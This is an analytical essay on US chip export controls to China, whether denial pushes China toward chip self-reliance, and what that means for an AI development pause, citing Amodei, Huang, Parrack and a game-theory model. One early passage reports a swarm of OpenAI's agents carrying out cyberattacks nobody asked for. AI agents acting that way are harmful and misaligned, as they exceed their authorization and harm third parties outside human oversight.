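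Nine of the eleven refusals led to a domestic product, after a median of five years. That success rate is too high to apply to excluded states in general, because most of these cases are well known because they produced something. Leaving out the three bombs, only two of the other eight refusals led to a product as good as the best abroad, and one of those, China's supercomputer, relied on an older line of processors.

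### The case for slowing down while denying chips

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

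In the same essay, Amodei argues that democracies slowing down on their own should give up no more than their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Stan reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and rented compute. In November, Amodei also called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

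Denial in this plan is thus meant to lengthen the American lead, which determines how much time the United States can spend on safety without an agreement. The first two steps don't rest on the small-club premise, and the November essay describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. The premise becomes important at the third step, and for anyone who wants a real pause. According to Anthropic's own June 2026 report, quoted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), a pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Goldstein points out that the report's discussion never mentions China.

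### Replies from Huang and Beijing

In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang argued that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that Huawei could use the protected home market that a ban would create to expand its scale and spread its technical standards, and that the United States had already made this mistake with 5G mobile networks.

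Huang doesn't oppose all denial. Two days later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and get more of them than any other country. His real disagreement with Amodei may be about the danger, since someone who sees no emergency has little reason to give anything up for extra time. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang said in August that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but in September put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

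Both men have money at stake. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, although licensed H200 sales there recently brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing that race down. These interests are a reason to check both men's arguments against other evidence, which exists for most of the arguments.

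China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, made a more substantial objection. He said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but is openly trying to hold China back and widen the American lead.

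Chinese state media have also made two claims about self-reliance that are hard to reconcile. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), experts said that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Nine days later an editorial, *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), said that Washington's quarrels would not affect the accelerating pace of China's progress. The editorial also said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the politicians who want to keep him out of China have broadly consistent aims.

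### From a refusal to a failed pause

Denial can undermine a pause by creating a new capable state only if four things happen. The excluded state must try harder, its effort must produce the capability, the result must be one more frontier-capable state, and that additional state must be able to defeat the pause.

There is good evidence that denying a country technology makes it try harder to develop its own. Chinese importers patented more after the American rule of 2007, and YMTC set out to remove American technology from its production. Firms on the Entity List are a partial exception, since some studies find they patented less. For the country as a whole, though, it is hard to believe Beijing would have spent as much on chips, or turned away as many Nvidia processors, if supplies had never been in doubt.

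It is much less certain that effort produces capability. Most of the quick products in the table came from engineers who had foreign training, foreign components or a programme already under way. The Soviet Union spent four decades on computers without catching up. Chinese executives describe a similar constraint in AI. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. Liang estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Feith (2026) told the Senate in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, in significant part because of the controls. Feith was defending those controls, but Epoch AI's forecasts for the next few years are consistent with that claim.

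Denial can hardly have added China to the group of frontier-capable states, because China was already near the frontier. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make frontier or near-frontier models, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek had reached that level with Nvidia chips. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, applies a stricter standard. It argues that the United States is the only country that can produce a frontier model and might therefore be able to pace itself alone.

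Whether the group has one member or two, the controls have mostly changed how secure China's place in it is. Before 2019 Chinese developers could buy whatever compute they could afford, while today much of their compute is rented, stockpiled or smuggled. Strict enforcement might take China out of the group for some years if its developers could no longer count on enough compute to train a leading model. China could then return in the 2030s with its own chips, and suppliers could no longer remove it.

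Nuclear history doesn't suggest that denial creates many new powers either, since it plausibly created no more than two nuclear-armed states and helped prevent two to five. However, the dozen or so countries that developed centrifuges largely on their own are a warning, because they became harder to stop without ever being counted as nuclear powers. An AI equivalent would be a state with its own chip factories that had not yet decided to train a frontier model.

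An agreed pause could survive the emergence of a new frontier-capable state, but a slowdown that depended on a lead over that state would fail. Under an agreed pause, the new state would be one more party to persuade and inspect. This would add real difficulty, but it would be manageable if the new state also feared losing control of AI. Most states with centrifuges never built a bomb, and a new AI state might have its own reasons for restraint.

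Denial could also wreck a pause without creating any new capability. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, if they thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. They would have the most reason to act before China's own chip industry matured.

### Why supply independence still matters

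Even if China was in the group all along, the source of its chips can still matter, because suppliers can now put pressure on China and would lose that leverage if it no longer depended on them. American control over reactor fuel gave the United States similar leverage over Taiwan, and helped to end Taiwan's weapons programme. The source of the chips might not matter much for an agreement between two willing governments.

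The comparison with fuel is limited because a reactor uses up its fuel, while a chip keeps working for years. Cutting off chips therefore restrains the growth of a country's compute more than its use of the compute it already has. If a government broke a pause with chips it already owned, a supplier could make the violation harder to expand but couldn't stop it.

Domestic production would also make an agreement harder to verify. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, even if it loses track of some, and customs records can reveal more. Outsiders have to estimate SMIC's output from teardowns and assumptions about defects. An inspector who doesn't know how many chips exist can't tell whether a country has declared them all. Similarly, American intelligence agencies underestimated nuclear programmes less often in states with power reactors.

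An independent producer may eventually supply others, as France did with nuclear technology. If China could export AI chips in large numbers, a state that the United States refused to supply could buy from Huawei. Any control on the spread of frontier AI would then need Beijing's consent, even if China kept to a pause.

So far there is little sign of such exports on a scale that matters. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so each chip it sent abroad would leave a domestic developer with less. The spread of Huawei's standards abroad, which Huang warned about, is therefore mainly a risk for the 2030s. It could happen earlier if Beijing accepted a shortage at home to win customers abroad, since a few thousand chips can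 establish a business relationship even though they can't train a leading model.

### Buying chips and making them

No country has supply independence for frontier AI chips. Even the United States is frontier-capable only because it can count on its foreign suppliers. Another rich state could become frontier-capable in the same way, by buying chips and electricity equipment and hiring skilled staff.

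Buying chips is far quicker than building a chip industry. A state with money and a willing supplier can build a data centre in a few years at most, whereas making its own chips requires a whole supply chain, and China's is still incomplete after more than a decade of effort. Unrestricted sales could therefore create frontier-capable states sooner than denial could by provoking self-reliance. States that became capable by buying chips would be easier to restrain, since most would want more later.

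Advanced chips are only one input to an AI model, so a fitting nuclear parallel for selling them to China would be the CIRUS research reactor, which saved Indian engineers years but left them to do the rest of the work. Amodei has compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), but that parallel is less apt because a weapon is a finished capability.

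### Does cutting off models push other states to build their own?

Denial has begun to cover finished AI models as well as chips. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from countries such as China, wherever in the world those companies are located. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Goldstein reports the order as part of a longer dispute between the company and the government, but a foreign ministry would still learn from it that access to the best American models can end suddenly.

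If Clayton and colleagues' model is right, other governments will start investing in alternatives before they are cut off. Some people in the industry already talk this way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he keeps building the most advanced AI himself partly because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply, though he also said that competition left him no choice. The post is evidence of one engineer's motive, but only weak evidence of what governments will do.

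For most states, the easiest response to losing an American model is to use a Chinese one. Chinese companies sell powerful models that are often cheaper than American ones, according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). India did much the same at Tarapur, where it replaced American fuel with French and Russian fuel. Restricting American models could increase China's influence without increasing the number of states that can build a frontier model.

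A government that wanted its own frontier model would still need many chips, and would have to get them from the United States or wait for Chinese ones. Cutting off a country's access to models while still selling it chips is probably the combination most likely to create a new frontier-capable state, because the country would have a reason to build its own model and could buy the chips to do it. The June order is too recent to test this, since nobody could have built a leading AI company in response within six months.

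### A pause of a year or two

Amodei's extra year or two is shorter than almost every build time in the table. The only exceptions are China's supercomputer and the first Soviet computer, which was built when computers were still experimental, one-off machines. If suppliers began denying a technology at the start of a two-year pause, the pause would almost certainly end before the denial could create a new capable state.

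For China, however, denial began years ago. A pause from 2027 to 2029 would fall seven to nine years after Huawei lost access to TSMC. The table shows that this is long enough to develop domestic products, and Huawei has done so, but its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. During a short pause, China's ability to continue alone would depend mostly on chips it already owned, rented or smuggled, so enforcement would matter more than the growth of its chip factories.

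Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months. If democracies may slow down by no more than their lead, the United States could gain much less than a year or two without an agreement. Parrack argues that its advantage in compute can make up the difference. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could then slow to the Chinese lab's speed without losing ground. A year's worth of progress would take 1.9 years, a gain of about 11 months.

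These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the compute advantage fell by half, to 1.75 times, research would be about 1.3 times as fast, and the gain would shrink from 11 months to four. A denial that backfired would therefore start to lose the United States time long before it produced a chip industry independent of foreign suppliers. A successful denial would gain time in the same way, and the evidence on China's total compute suggests that the controls have gained some for the next few years.

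The estimate assumes that China has to do its own research. Parrack warns that the United States has almost no real lead if Chinese developers can steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or train their own models on its answers. Chip controls do little to prevent either, and a slowdown in American progress would make it easier for Chinese developers to keep up by copying. Parrack thinks a slowdown would also give American labs time to improve their security.

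### A pause of a decade or more

A ten-year pause would stop the frontier from advancing, so the time to a first product would be a better guide than the time to parity to how long other states would take to catch up. The median time to a first product is five years, well within the pause.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at least half of Nvidia's in 2026. A few more years at that rate would give Chinese developers a stock of chips comparable to what American companies had when the pause began, and better training methods would reduce the number they needed. I would therefore not expect chip controls alone to sustain a ten-year pause. By the mid-2030s, the pause would depend on China's consent. That would probably be true even if denial had no effect on China's motivation, because China already wanted a domestic chip industry before 2019.

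Under pacing, the frontier keeps moving but more slowly, so catching up is easier than in an unrestrained race and harder than during a full pause.

The disagreement between Amodei's supporters and Huang's is partly about which of these periods matters. Rhodium Group traces it to whether fully self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive advantage or have effects that spread gradually. If the next two or three years are decisive, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 comes too late to be a reason against denial now. If AI's effects build up over decades, Huang's warning about a protected Huawei deserves much more weight. But he would still have to explain why Beijing would remain dependent on American chips if it were allowed to buy them, when it has been turning away H200s that Washington was willing to license.

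### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed a different approach in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The paper uses game theory to study a race towards a dangerous technology, in which competitors neglect safety to get there first. The leader may do better by sharing some of its knowledge with a rival that agrees to stop racing. They named the approach after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to make sure they do.

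An invented example shows why both sides might accept. Suppose that success is worth 100, and that racing carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If there is no disaster, the leader wins 80% of the time and the rival 20%. On average, racing brings them

leader: 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64

rival: 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16.

If the rival drops out, the leader can take more care, and the risk of disaster falls to 5%. The two sides then have an average of 95 to divide instead of 80. Any deal that gives the rival between 16 and 31 leaves both sides better off than a race.

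If denial backfired, the leader would have to concede much more to get this deal. Suppose the rival built a chip industry that increased its chance of winning to 35%. The rival would then want at least 28 to stop, and the leader would be willing to offer up to 43. A deal would still be possible, because avoiding the race would still be worth 15 to the two sides together. The leader therefore has a reason to negotiate before the rival becomes independent.

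But sharing can strengthen the rival. Suppose the shared technology would raise the rival's chance of winning a resumed race to 40%. Racing would then be worth 32 to the rival, more than the 31 that the leader could offer in the original example. The rival would do best to take the technology and break its promise. To prevent this, the leader has to share technology that is useful in peace but of little help in a race, or be able to detect cheating early enough to respond.

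Nuclear suppliers could do this to some extent by selling power reactors while withholding the plants that make weapons material. This separation is harder in AI because the chips that run models for customers can also train new ones. A leader could share medicines discovered by AI, or access to a model running on the leader's own computers, more safely than it could share chips or a model's weights. Cheating is also hard to detect. Anthropic's June report noted that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

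The example also assumes that each side cares only about its own gains. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, whatever else it gains. If rank matters that much, there may be no division that both governments accept. Salib proposes that the United States be prepared to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual slowdown. That would be a return to denial, but China could end the restrictions by agreeing to slow down, whereas today's chip controls offer it nothing in return for restraint.

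Amodei wants restraint from China without supplying it with chips, and Huang wants to supply chips without asking for restraint, so neither proposes the trade that Stafford and Trager describe. Chips might not be enough of a reward in any case, since Beijing already turns H200s away and is unlikely to give up much for the right to buy more. Access to better chipmaking machines would be a more attractive offer, because Chinese fabs have kept buying all the foreign machines they can get. But it would also do the most to make China independent if the agreement later broke down.
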